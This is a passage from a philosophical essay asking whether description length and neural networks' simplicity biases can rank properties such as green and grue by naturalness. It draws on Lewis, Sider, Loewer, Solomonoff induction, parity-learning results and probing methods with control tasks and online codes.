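| bleen | (blue and T) or (green and not T) | bleen |

Each of the long definitions contains four predicate occurrences. Swapping "green" with "grue" and "blue" with "bleen" throughout the table turns the second column into the third. Length alone therefore cannot distinguish the two vocabularies.

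The symmetry holds for programs too. Suppose a numbered list of green and blue stones begins with those observed before t. The record for grue is the record for green with every bit after t flipped. Let V be a machine that runs each program as U does and then flips those bits in the output. V is universal if U is. Flipping the bits twice restores the original, so the shortest program for green on V is the shortest program for grue on U, and vice versa. Switching from U to V therefore reverses which property is simpler and leaves the size of the difference in bits unchanged.

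Sider shows that the same construction works for any property p and any unrelated property u, not only for colour and time. Something is grue-p if it has both p and u, or neither. It then has p if and only if it has both grue-p and u, or neither. If p is cruelty and u is being done on a Tuesday, the rival to cruelty belongs to cruel acts done on Tuesdays and to non-cruel acts done on other days. Someone who took the rival as basic could define cruelty as briefly as we can define the rival.

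A device needs a light sensor to sort green stones from blue ones, and also a clock to sort grue stones from bleen ones. This asymmetry is real and comes from how light affects sensors. Description length reflects it only if we choose a language whose basic predicates match what sensors respond to.

### Lewis's one-axiom argument

Lewis encountered the problem in his theory of laws, on which the laws are the regularities in the true system that best combines simplicity and strength. The theory is meant to explain why it is an accident that every solid lump of gold weighs less than a million pounds, but presumably a law that every solid lump of uranium-235 weighs less than that.

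In 1983 Lewis pointed out that a free choice of vocabulary would wreck this explanation. He imagined a predicate F that applies to everything if a certain theory is true and to nothing if it is false, so the single axiom ∀xFx, or "everything is F", can replace the whole theory. Sider (2025), in *Accept No Substitutes*, considers the case in which F applies only to things in worlds exactly like ours. The axiom then rules out every other way the world could have been, so no system could be stronger, and hardly any could be shorter. Every truth follows from it, including the one about gold, so every regularity becomes a law. Like the input 0 for the coin tosses on machine B, the axiom is short only because someone built the content into the language.

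Lewis's remedy allows only perfectly natural predicates as basic, which excludes both F and "grue". Measuring description length then requires already having a list of the perfectly natural properties. Given that list, we can use description length to rank all the other properties, but not to determine which properties belong on the list.

Drobňák (2019), in *Naturalness of Properties and Simplicity of Theories*, finds the same limit in Williams's proposal to measure the simplicity of theories in fundamental terms. The proposal fails when the competing theories specify which properties are fundamental. Suppose one physicist takes charge as basic, and another takes being fringe and being remote, the properties from the earlier adjacency example. Each theory may be shorter than its rival when we write both in its own basic terms. We would need to know which terms are fundamental before we could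 use length to decide between the theories.

### Adding more data

A constant stops mattering as the data grow only if the gap in complexity between the candidates grows too. Defenders of Kolmogorov complexity often reply that enough data will make the constant irrelevant, but the gap between green and grue does not grow. A single instruction to flip the bits after t converts a green record of any length into the grue record, so the two complexities differ by no more than the length of that instruction, however many stones there are.

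The gap does grow when one property helps predict other things better than its rival does. Suppose we record how hard each stone is, and classifying the stones by one property instead of its rival saves an average of 0.3 bits per stone. After 667 stones, the saving exceeds 200 bits. If c is 100, switching to the other language can no longer reverse the result.

Solomonoff's theory of prediction supports a more general version of the reply. It gives a program of length n a weight of 2^−n, so shorter programs count for more, and it predicts the next bit of a string from the weighted programs that fit the bits so far. These weights act as prior probabilities and depend on the machine, but Neth explains that once we adjust the priors to obey the ordinary laws of probability, their predictions almost surely converge as the data accumulate.

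Convergence may come too late to help with grue. Suppose the shortest program for "all emeralds are grue" is ten bits shorter than the one for "all emeralds are green" on some machine. If we consider only those two programs, the odds favour grue by 2^10 to 1, about a thousand to one. Emeralds observed before t leave these odds unchanged, because both hypotheses predict them equally well. The first green emerald after t refutes the grue hypothesis, but not versions that switch at later dates. Neth grants that long-run convergence is a kind of objectivity, but notes that it gives us no reason to expect the next emerald to be green.

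Neth's main objection is that the convergence result applies only to uncomputable priors, which no computer can calculate. He uses an argument that Putnam published in 1963. For any computable prior, we can construct a string by always choosing a next bit to which the prior gives a probability of at most one half. A program can generate this string, but the prior never predicts it better than chance. Different computable priors may fail on different strings. Two computable approximations to Solomonoff's theory may therefore fail to converge, and there may even be a positive probability that shared evidence drives them towards complete disagreement. Requiring all acceptable approximations to agree in the long run would mean ruling out some computable patterns in advance, which the theory was supposed to avoid. Because a working detector has to be computable, it can't rely on the convergence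 result.

Even the full result would not give us an objective ranking of properties. People who use different machines may come to agree about the next observation but still disagree about whether green or grue has the shorter definition. Lewis thought there was a fact about which was more natural, and agreement about observations does not settle it.

### A privileged machine

Another reply is that some universal machines are better than others. Machine B looks contrived, and Müller tried to explain why without relying on taste. B can imitate N using one bit, but N can imitate B only if given all million coin tosses. Perhaps contrived machines are in general the ones that are hard to imitate.

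Müller made this precise by considering a universal machine fed random bits. The bits can make it behave like a second machine, then like a third, and so on. If the share of time it spent as each machine settled to a stable value in the long run, we could use those shares as the machines' weights. B would presumably get very little weight.

He proved that there are no such shares for the set of all universal machines. His proof constructs an endless series of machines, M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on, in which i random bits turn the i-th machine into the next one with probability 1 − 2^−i. Multiplying the probabilities 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on gives a process starting at M₁ about a 29 per cent chance of moving along the series for ever. The process can therefore leave machines and never return to them, and the shares of time it spends on each machine never become stable.

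Some smaller sets of machines do have stable shares. But if we rename the outputs of all the machines in such a set in the same way, the resulting set has stable shares too. Müller compares this to describing the particles in a box of gas, where we could list either positions or velocities first and neither order is the right one. He concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine will face this ambiguity and fail. The flip that exchanges green and grue is a renaming of the same kind, so a criterion can favour green only if it treats some renamings differently from others, and it needs a reason for doing so.

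Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, point out that choosing a machine is equivalent to choosing a scheme for encoding other machines. They think it is easier to argue that an encoding is intuitively natural than that a machine is. This may be right, but then we are judging naturalness by intuition, when we wanted to judge it by the measure.

Sterkenburg makes a related objection. Solomonoff's predictors have the distinctive merit of eventually learning any computable pattern, whichever universal machine we use, so an argument for one particular machine must appeal to something else. He thinks such arguments look suspiciously like arguments for an inductive bias, an assumption about which patterns to expect. Every predictor favours simplicity by some standard, because every probability distribution corresponds to a code that gives more probable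 things shorter descriptions. In *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (2016), he had already argued that Solomonoff's theory does not justify a general preference for simple hypotheses.

A follower of Lewis could say that some machines are privileged by the nature of the world, namely those whose basic instructions correspond to the perfectly natural properties. Naturalness would then be as objective as Lewis thought. But we could not identify those machines without already knowing which properties are perfectly natural, so this repeats his original remedy.

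### Paying for definitions

It may be more promising to let the data select the vocabulary. Suppose we start from some base language and allow people to introduce new predicates, provided that they count the length of the definitions. The total cost of a vocabulary V is then

L(V) + L(T | V) + L(D | T, V)

The first term is the length of the definition of V, the second is the length of a theory T stated in V, and the third is the length of a description of the data D that uses both V and T. The best vocabulary is the one that allows the shortest total length.

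This removes the advantage of Lewis's F, as long as F is not in the base language. If a theory takes 10,000 bits to state, the definition of F has to contain the same information, so replacing the theory with ∀xFx saves nothing. A useful predicate still shortens the total description. For example, a predicate that takes 300 bits to define and saves 20 bits at each use is worth introducing if the theory uses it more than fifteen times.

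The same accounting can break the symmetry between green and grue. Suppose a speaker's base language contains "grue", "bleen" and T but not "green", and t is now past. Emeralds, grass and eighteen other kinds of thing stayed green throughout. To state these twenty generalisations in her base language, she needs four predicate occurrences for the colour each time, or 80 in total. If she defines "green" first, she needs four for the definition and one for each generalisation, or 24. A speaker who started with "green" needs only 20 and has no use for "grue". Both speakers now have a reason to use "green", and their totals differ by four however many green kinds they discover.

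The world breaks the symmetry here, because defining "grue" would have saved more space if all those things had turned blue at t. Sider's example of schmass works in the same way. A thing's schmass is its mass if it has unit negative charge, and twice its mass otherwise. Charge and schmass determine everything that charge and mass determine, so counting primitives gives no reason to prefer either pair. But if mass appears repeatedly in the laws, a physicist who starts with schmass can save space by defining mass once.

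This method does not help while t is still in the future, since "all emeralds are grue" then needs only one colour predicate in the grue speaker's language and fits everything observed so far. It also does not work for every base language, because someone can always start with a language in which F is basic and takes no bits to define. The method can still provide agreement among a limited range of languages. If one vocabulary gives a total more than 2c bits shorter than another's, it also gives the shorter total in every base language whose totals are within c bits of ours. Unlike Lewis's remedy, this method does not require every base predicate to be perfectly natural, but we still have to exclude the most contrived languages.

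The result also depends on the data. Defining a predicate for spoons might shorten the total description of records of kitchens, but it would not shorten that of records of particle collisions. A complete record of the world would remove this dependence, but any record we can compile depends on what we chose to observe. A vocabulary selected in this way could therefore be objective in the sense that it is the best one for those data in a wide range of languages, while still reflecting the interests of the people who collected them.

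### Laws and vocabulary chosen together

Barry Loewer's package deal account uses a similar competition to explain what laws and fundamental properties are. Lewis fixes the vocabulary in advance, whereas Loewer's candidates are packages of laws and vocabulary. The standards of fundamental physics decide which package is best, and the fundamental properties are the ones that appear in its laws. *What Breathers Fire into the Equations* (Loewer 2021) presents the account as a descendant of Lewis's theory that does not depend on "metaphysically elite" properties.

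Loewer can't disqualify F for not being perfectly natural, so he has to rely on the standards of physics to exclude it. They plausibly do, because nobody could derive a prediction from "everything is F" without first learning what F means, and that would require stating the whole theory. But a standard that takes this into account in effect counts definitions towards a theory's complexity. If it ignored them, the one-axiom package would rank highest.

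Sider suggests a test for the objectivity of laws that we can also apply to Loewer's fundamental properties. Suppose that different communities measure simplicity and strength in different but acceptable ways. Statements about laws are objective if they have the same truth value on all of these measures. Otherwise "law" is like "cool song", which different subcultures in Brooklyn apply to different sounds according to their own tastes. Lewis hoped that the world is such that every acceptable measure yields the same laws.

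Loewer's account also depends on the world being one where every acceptable standard selects the same package, including its vocabulary. In such a world, the fundamental properties pass Sider's test. If different standards select different packages, two communities could disagree about which properties are fundamental without either being mistaken. Lewis's view does not allow this, because the perfectly natural properties are fixed before any systems are compared. Stipulating that "fundamental" refers to whatever our present standards select would let the term apply even to worlds without physicists, but Lewis said that a similar move about laws only makes the problem harder to state.

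Jonathan Cohen and Craig Callender go further with their better best system account, in which we choose a set of basic kinds and then ask which system best organises the facts stated in those terms. The laws are relative to that choice, so biologists and economists can have laws of their own without defining their kinds in terms of physics. Which laws go with a given set of kinds can be an objective matter. But on this account no set is objectively privileged, so green is not more natural than grue in Lewis's sense. We may have good reasons to choose "green", but they depend on what we want from a theory. A detector based on this account could measure how simple a property is relative to a stated vocabulary, but it could not determine which vocabulary is right.

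Cohen and Callender also argue that Lewis's approach separates laws from scientific practice. Their example, which Sider quotes, is the Eightfold Way, a scheme in which Murray Gell-Mann and others arranged two families of subatomic particles into groups of eight. They say it relied on a new fundamental property, fractional charge. Even if Gell-Mann had all the facts, reasoned impeccably, and found the best system for the kinds he had chosen, Lewis could not guarantee that the Eightfold Way was a law, because fractional charge might not be perfectly natural.

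Sider replies that scientists who follow the best methods can still be wrong. He also doubts that the example is coherent. If fractional charge has a fairly short definition in perfectly natural terms, we can substitute the definition wherever the term appears. The resulting system is nearly as simple as Gell-Mann's and equally strong, so it would presumably win Lewis's competition. Likewise, Newton's equation F = ma would survive if position and time were fundamental, since we could replace acceleration with the second derivative of position with respect to time. If fractional charge has only an enormously long definition, or none, Sider thinks the term would not refer to any such complicated property and would be empty, like "phlogiston", the name of a substance that chemists once wrongly believed was released in burning.

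If Sider is right, a vocabulary that compresses the facts well can express the laws as long as its predicates have short definitions in perfectly natural terms, even if they aren't perfectly natural themselves. This is reassuring for Lewis's theory of laws, but it limits what we could discover with a detector based on compression. When two vocabularies are easy to define in terms of each other, their total description lengths will be almost the same, and the small difference may depend on the base language. We could then use compression to reject a vocabulary that includes F, but not to determine whether acceleration or position is closer to being perfectly natural.

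Any detector of this kind also needs a base language. A neural network has something similar, because its design and training make some functions much easier to learn than others.

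## What trained networks find simple

We can find out which functions are simple for a neural network, which has no list of basic instructions, by setting its parameters at random many times and counting how often each function turns up. The counts depend on the network's architecture (the number of layers, the connections between them and the operation each unit performs) and on its initialisation (the probability distribution that supplies the starting parameters). Let P(f) be the probability that a network with random parameters computes the function f. As with any probability distribution, we can treat −log₂ P(f) as the length of f in bits. A function that one random network in eight computes has a length of 3 bits, and a one-in-a-million function has a length of about 20 bits.

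Training adds an optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters. Because it does this in small steps, it may rarely reach some functions that the network could compute. Architecture, initialisation and optimiser together play the same role as the choice of universal machine in Kolmogorov complexity. Changing any of them can make a function simpler or more complex for the network.

### Random networks with seven inputs

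*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) reports estimates of P(f), the probability that a network with random parameters computes the function f. The network had seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one binary output. Seven binary inputs can be combined in 2^7, or 128, ways, and a function assigns 0 or 1 to each combination, so there are 2^128 possible functions, or about 3.4 × 10^38. The network could compute almost all of them. Among ten billion random networks, a few functions turned up again and again, whereas if every function were equally likely, the networks would almost certainly all have computed different ones. The r-th most common function had a probability of roughly 1/(89r), so about 1 per cent of random networks computed the most common one. If the same formula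 holds for functions too rare to observe, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude.

The common functions were simple ones, as an earlier result about input-output maps had led the researchers to expect:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f)+b)

K(f) is an estimate of f's complexity, and a and b are constants that depend on the network but not on f. If a is 1, ten more bits of complexity lower the maximum probability by a factor of about a thousand. The bound holds only if, among other conditions, the rule for turning parameters into functions is itself simple and many parameter settings yield the same function. It implies that a common function must be simple, but not that every simple function is common. Most random networks, however, compute functions whose probabilities are close to the maximum.

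Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so K has to be a substitute. Valle Pérez and colleagues mainly used a measure based on Lempel–Ziv compression. It cuts the column of 128 answers into successive pieces, each just long enough not to have appeared before. It then averages the number of pieces from reading the column forwards and backwards, and multiplies that average by log₂ 128, which is 7. A constant function scores 7 by definition. Other measures, such as the size of a minimised Boolean expression, gave similar results, and the researchers left open which one best captures regularity in the real world. The Lempel–Ziv score depends on the order in which we list the inputs, and it counts the digits of π as complex although a short program generates them.

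The preference for simplicity hardly changed with the initialisations in this experiment, so some other property of the networks might have explained why they generalise well. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023; published in *Nature Communications* in 2025), Mingard, Rees and colleagues varied the preference by switching to tanh units and increasing the spread of the starting weights from 1 to 8. They trained ten-layer networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. About 1.8 × 10^19 functions fit the training half perfectly, so a learner that picks one of these at random does no better than chance on the test half. The networks with a spread of 1 did much better on simple target functions than those with a spread of 8, but both did badly on very complex targets.

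Even when the starting weights had a spread of 8, the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. Random networks still mostly computed complex functions, because the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity and the probability of each function did not halve as quickly. With a spread of 1, the fall in probability nearly cancelled the growth in number, and random networks were distributed almost evenly over the levels of complexity. Two networks with the same architecture and data can therefore differ greatly in which functions are simple for them, only because their starting weights differ.

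Architecture also matters. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) cites work by Teney and colleagues showing that most random networks of a given design compute functions of a characteristic complexity, often a low one. According to Paren's *Sometimes less is more* (2026), the same group later designed units that favour complex functions. As for the optimiser, *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that keeping a network's weights small, a common practice in training, is already a very strong prior for algorithmic simplicity. If that is right, the Lempel–Ziv experiments are not the only support for the link with Kolmogorov complexity. But Kolmogorov complexity depends on a choice of machine, so this would not show that the network's language is the privileged one.

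Sterkenburg doubts that it is useful, or even meaningful, to treat the prior that Mingard and colleagues found as a stand-in for a universal preference for simplicity. He thinks they identified a particular bias that resembles one popular type of compression, and that we still need to ask what kinds of data this bias suits. A follower of Lewis also has to ask whether the bias ranks properties in the same order as their definitions do, and one function gives a clear reason to doubt that it does.

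### Parity

The parity function outputs 1 if its input contains an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise. A one-line program computes it for inputs of any length by starting from 0 and flipping the answer at every 1. The function looks complicated in other description languages. For seven inputs, if we list its answers to all 128 combinations in numerical order, the list breaks into 13 Lempel–Ziv pieces and has a complexity score of 91. Writing the function as a list of cases joined by "or", where each case specifies the values of some inputs, takes 64 cases that each mention all seven inputs.

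Parity is simpler for some architectures than for others, just as it is simpler in some languages than in others. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) compares two kinds of random network on five-bit inputs. An LSTM reads one symbol at a time and updates a memory, which suits the flipping rule for parity. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, processes the whole input through attention, which computes weighted averages over positions. Converting the frequencies into code lengths gives a measure of the difference between the two.

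| Source of random five-bit functions | How often parity appears | Length of parity |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform choice among all 2^32 functions | Less than once in 2 billion | About 31 bits |
| Random LSTMs | Over 60,000 times as often | About 15 bits |
| Random transformers | Never in 10 million samples | Probably more than 21 bits |

*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) explains the difficulty by average sensitivity, which is the number of input bits that would change the output if flipped alone, averaged over all inputs. With 101 bits, a function that copies the first bit has an average sensitivity of 1. The majority function, which outputs 1 if more than half the bits are 1s, has an average sensitivity of about 8. Parity has the highest possible value, 101, because flipping any bit changes the output.

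Because attention averages over positions, changing one bit among n usually changes the result by only about 1/n. A transformer that computes parity must amplify these effects until each can reverse the answer, which also magnifies small errors in its parameters. Hahn and Rofin prove this for sufficiently wide transformers with outputs of 1 and −1. As inputs grow longer, even a tiny random change to the parameters produces an average squared change in the output of at least about s/n, where s is the average sensitivity. This ratio shrinks towards 0 for majority but is 1 for parity, the same error as answering 0 to every input. The parameters that compute parity are therefore isolated from those of similar functions, and an optimiser that moves in small steps is unlikely to find them.

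The difficulty is in learning parity, since transformers can express it. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, prove that a one-layer transformer cannot compute parity, but that four layers are enough under fairly realistic conditions. Parity is also easier to learn if the transformer can write down intermediate results, a technique called chain of thought. It can then record the parity so far after each bit, so that every step depends on only two bits. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) notes that this greatly reduces the sensitivity to small parameter changes, although transformers without it still struggle to learn parity on long inputs. Whether parity counts as simple for a transformer thus depends partly on whether it can write down intermediate results.

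Paren's experiments allow a direct comparison with definition length. In his version of the task, only half of the input bits count towards the parity, and the network has to discover which half. There are 12,870 ways to choose half of 16 bits, so specifying the right one takes about 14 bits. For 22 bits there are 705,432 ways, which takes about 19. The definition thus grows by less than six bits, but a fully connected network that could learn the 16-bit task from 8,000 examples needed ten times as many for the 22-bit task. A transformer given 240,000 examples and 300,000 training steps still reached only 70 per cent accuracy on the 22-bit task, where guessing gives 50. (The transformer had about 35 times as many parameters, so this is not a controlled comparison of the two designs.)

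### Texture and other shortcuts

Image textures are easy for networks to learn but apparently have no short definition. Many image classifiers are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image, so they can easily learn a pattern that repeats across a surface, like the wrinkles in an elephant's skin. To define that texture in physical terms, we would have to specify the range of sizes, depths and spacings of the wrinkles, and how they look in different light and from different distances.

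In 2019 Geirhos and colleagues tested whether image classifiers rely more on texture or on shape. They made images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a boat with the texture of a chair. A classifier's shape bias is the share of images it classifies by shape, leaving out those it classifies by neither shape nor texture. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that standard networks such as ResNet-50 typically choose the texture on 70 to 80 per cent of trials.

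Recent work has cast doubt on what these scores measure. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) objects that the "texture" in the test images also carries colour and local shape, such as contours and parts of outlines. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) gives further examples of textures that contain shapes. *Visual Anagrams* found that masking the background texture raised the shape bias of ordinary networks about as much as training on stylised images appeared to. The score can therefore rise without the network changing. The original results are good evidence that many classifiers rely on local surface patterns, but not that they ignore shape.

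Texture is an example of a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in training but may fail elsewhere. Shah and colleagues examined this problem in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020). They called a feature simpler if a boundary with fewer straight pieces could separate the classes. In Paren's summary, they found that networks may rely entirely on the simplest feature even when others are more predictive, that this can harm performance, and that standard remedies such as combining several networks do little to help.

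Paren found a similar pattern in newer experiments. He gave networks five weak cues, each matching the correct answer 60 per cent of the time, and one strong cue that always matched it. With 8,000 examples, both transformers and fully connected networks fitted the training data almost perfectly, but they had difficulty learning the strong cue when it was a parity of ten or more bits. When the weak cues were only two bits long, this difficulty began at fourteen bits.

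*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) proposes a formula for when a network will abandon a shortcut. The formula is based on two-part description length, under which a longer but more accurate rule gives a shorter total description once there are enough examples. If the more accurate rule takes L more bits to describe and saves D bits per example, the network should switch to it after L/D examples. For instance, if a shape rule is 2,000 bits longer than a colour rule and saves 0.4 bits per example, the network should switch to the shape rule after 5,000 examples.

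They tested this with handwritten digits that a network had to sort into small and large numbers. The colour of each digit was a simple but unreliable clue. Networks relied on colour when they had few examples and switched to the digit's shape when they had more. In another version, each image also had a watermark that helped to identify its source, and so to predict its label. Networks used shape with intermediate amounts of data and watermarks with more. Across all settings, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. This supports the formula, but not any particular ranking of properties by naturalness, because the researchers estimated the length of each rule from how quickly a network learns it. As they point out, this length depends partly on the learner's built-in assumptions.

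### Three departures from Lewis's measure

These results suggest three reasons why a network's ranking may differ from one based on definitions in perfectly natural terms. One is that the network's primitives are its inputs. A digital photograph records the red, green and blue light at each pixel, so a network can detect a green patch by comparing three numbers. No pixel records electric charge, although charge has the shortest possible definition if it is perfectly natural. Language models receive tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They can detect whether a passage contains the word "cruel" much more easily than whether it describes a cruel act.

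The inputs also determine how a network treats green and grue. Among things that are either green or blue, grue is the negated parity of "green" and "observed before t". A bias towards low sensitivity therefore favours green in a network with those two inputs, but would favour grue if "grue" replaced "green" as an input. Because a camera supplies something close to "green", the network's preference is not independent evidence that green is more natural.

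Frequency also makes what networks learn diverge from what is natural. Suppose a property takes L bits to learn, appears in a fraction q of the examples and saves s bits each time it appears. Learning it gives a net saving only after L/(qs) examples. If L is 2,000 and s is 1, that takes 20,000 examples for a property found in a tenth of them, but 20 million for one found in one example in ten thousand. Lewis's measure could still rank the two equally, because gold's scarcity doesn't make being a gold atom any less natural. This calculation extends Marty and colleagues' formula beyond what they tested, since they varied the complexity and reliability of features but not their frequency.

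Training also rewards a network only for predicting well on the distribution its examples come from. If watermarks improve its predictions there, training favors learning them, however arbitrary they are. Two properties that always occur together in the training data are equally useful for prediction, even if one has a far shorter definition and they never occur together elsewhere. The network will tend to learn whichever is easier to compute from its inputs.

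### Whether scale and varied data help

A defender of learned simplicity could reply that these faults come from small models and narrow data. A model with enough capacity can build its own concepts from pixels, a large dataset contains many examples of rare properties, and a varied one exposes shortcuts. Each of these claims is partly true, some more than others.

The choice of inputs adds a fixed amount to the length of a definition, so it should matter less as data increases. In Paren's experiments, a transformer with 80,000 examples of an 18-bit task did no better than guessing after 10,000 steps, even on its training data, but was perfect after 100,000. Improvement can be slow, however. When he increased both the number of examples, from 2,400 to 240,000, and the number of steps a hundredfold, the largest task the transformer could learn grew from 14 bits to 20, a gain of about six bits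 of definition length. In one case, thirty times as much data, twice the width and twice the training steps gave worse results, because the number of steps had not kept up with the data. Parity is an unusually hard function, so these figures probably exaggerate the difficulty of learning ordinary properties, but they show that a property with a short definition can remain hard to learn at scale. A network also cannot learn about charge from any amount of data if nothing in its inputs depends on charge.

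More data also helps models learn rare properties. With a thousand times as many examples, a property that is a thousand times rarer but equally hard to learn can become worth learning. But the common property still becomes worth learning after fewer examples and saves more bits in total. If a detector ranks properties by how early or how thoroughly a model learns them, frequency will affect the ranking until both properties are fully learned. To remove this effect, researchers would have to balance the examples by hand, which they can do only for candidates they have already thought of.

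More data of the same kind can worsen the dependence on one distribution, as it did when networks moved from digit shapes to watermarks. More varied data is more promising, because Marty and colleagues' formula implies that more diverse sources make a robust feature more useful than a simple shortcut. The formula also implies that networks will take longer to adopt the watermarks if there are more patterns to memorise, and the group's experiments support this. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025), networks relied more on shape when their training images were changed to resemble a developing child's visual experience. This suggests that the preference for texture is not a fixed feature of network design. However, the result depends on the disputed shape-bias score, and it is weak evidence about the much larger models of 2026 because it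 concerns image classifiers trained on up to about 1.5 million images.

A varied dataset is still a single distribution that mixes several sources. It exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut fails in at least one source, and people usually choose the sources because they already suspect that some cue is unreliable. Nothing in the data distinguishes a cue that works in every source from a robust feature. Being grue is such a cue, because every emerald photographed before t is grue, whichever camera took the picture.

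## Measuring how cheaply a model encodes a property

Random networks show which functions suit an architecture before training. We can measure how easily a particular property can be read off a trained model by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from the model's activations.

Suppose we want to know how well an image model encodes greenness. We collect 1,000 photographs and label each one green or not green. We run the model on them without changing its parameters and record the activations at one layer, so that each photograph becomes a list of numbers h. We then train a linear probe on some of the photographs and test it on the rest. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results to a constant, and converts the total, w·h + b, into a probability that the photograph is green. Because it can only add weighted activations, it does well only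 if the model has already computed features whose weighted sum separates green photographs from the others.

### Control tasks

A more flexible probe may compute much of a property itself instead of reading it from the model's activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if the activations preserve all the information in the input, a flexible enough probe with enough examples can learn any property from them. They studied ELMo, a language model from 2018, using probes that assigned each word in a sentence one of 45 parts of speech. For comparison, they devised a control task, which gives every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stays the same wherever the word appears. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them word by word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy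 on the control task.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes were almost equally accurate on the real labels. But the one with 1,000 hidden units could also memorise most of the random labels, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second.

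*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says that high selectivity indicates that a representation encodes a property, while low selectivity is inconclusive. This may be too simple. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probing method that reached 74 per cent accuracy on random parts of speech, which made it look unselective although other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper questions whether success on random labels must be due to the probe alone. The labels are random, but they depend on which word is present, so a representation that makes words easy to tell apart may also contribute.

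### The online code

Accuracy also ignores how many examples a probe needed. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, take this into account by measuring how many bits it would take to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. In their online code, the sender transmits the first block of labels without using a probe. Sender and receiver then train identical probes on that block, and the sender uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until the receiver has all the labels. The total is

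L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ p_θᵢ(y_{tᵢ+1}, …, y_{tᵢ₊₁} | x_{tᵢ+1}, …, x_{tᵢ₊₁})

Here K is the number of possible labels, the y's are the labels and the x's are the activations. Block i ends at label tᵢ, and θᵢ stands for the probe's parameters after training on the first tᵢ labels. The sum runs over every block after the first.

Suppose a property has 1,000 binary labels, half of them positive, and the first block contains 100. Each label in that block takes log₂ 2, or 1 bit, to encode. After that, a label to which the probe assigns a probability of 0.93 takes −log₂ 0.93, or about 0.1 bit. If the remaining 900 labels average 0.1 bit, they take 90 bits, and the total is 190. Random labels are unrelated to the activations, so the probe can do no better than assign each a probability of one half, and the total is about 1,000 bits. If another property takes 400 labels to learn, at 1 bit each, and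 the other 600 take 0.1 bit each, its total is 460 bits, although the probe ends up equally accurate on both properties.

Voita and Titov found a case where accuracy and code length rank two tasks differently. ELMo's lowest layer gives each word a single representation, whatever its context. At this layer, their probe was more accurate on random parts of speech (96.3 per cent) than on real ones (93.7 per cent), presumably because the random label depends only on the word, while the real one sometimes depends on the sentence. But the random labels took 302 kilobits to send and the real ones only 173, because the probe learned the real ones from fewer examples. Across ten probe designs at this layer, accuracy was higher on the random labels for eight, while the code was shorter for the real labels every time. A second way of measuring code length, which explicitly includes the bits needed to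 describe the probe's weights, gave the same result.

The online code is a description length in which the model's activations serve as the base language. This length excludes the bits needed to describe the model that computes them. If a model happened to have a direction for grue, grue would have a short code for the same reason that ∀xFx is short in a language where Lewis's predicate F is basic. So a short code means that a property is simple given the model, and we still need to ask how the model came to encode it that way.

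### Probing for grue

If we collect all our labels before the cut-off date t, the online code cannot distinguish green from grue. The two properties then have the same labels, so the same probe trained the same way gives them the same code length, whatever the model encodes.

We can get different labels by choosing a cut-off date t in the past. Suppose we have 1,000 photographs in random order, with 250 each of green things before t, blue things before t, green things after t and blue things after t. The result for grue depends on whether the activations encode the date. The table assumes that a probe learns any property with its own direction as quickly as in the 190-bit example.

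| What the activations encode | Code length of green | Code length of grue |
|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 190 | About 1,000 |
| Colour and date, in separate directions | 190 | About 1,000 with a linear probe, less with a flexible one |
| Colour, date and grue, in separate directions | 190 | 190 |
| Grue and date, in separate directions | About 1,000 with a linear probe, less with a flexible one | 190 |

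In the first row, knowing an object's colour does not help predict whether it is grue, because only half the green things are grue. In the second, the activations contain the necessary information, but a linear probe cannot use it. If colour and date are the two axes of a square, the grue things lie at two opposite corners, and no straight line separates those corners from the other two. The linear probe can do no better than give every photograph a probability of one half. A probe with a hidden layer can learn the pattern, though it will probably need more examples than it needs for green. The last row is the second with green and grue swapped, so the symmetry that Goodman noticed between languages also holds between possible models.

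We could also train a probe only on photographs from before t and see how it classifies later ones, which comes closer to testing induction. In the first two rows the probe would still classify by colour, since the date never varied in training, but in the last it would classify by grue. Again, the outcome reflects what the model already encodes.

We therefore need to find out whether the model encodes the date. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with a similar problem in probes that predict whether patching in a state from a language model's written reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising a state's position. One of the paper's two controls gives all states at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by recovering the position. The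 other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which leaves position as the only clue. All 50 of the paper's main probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

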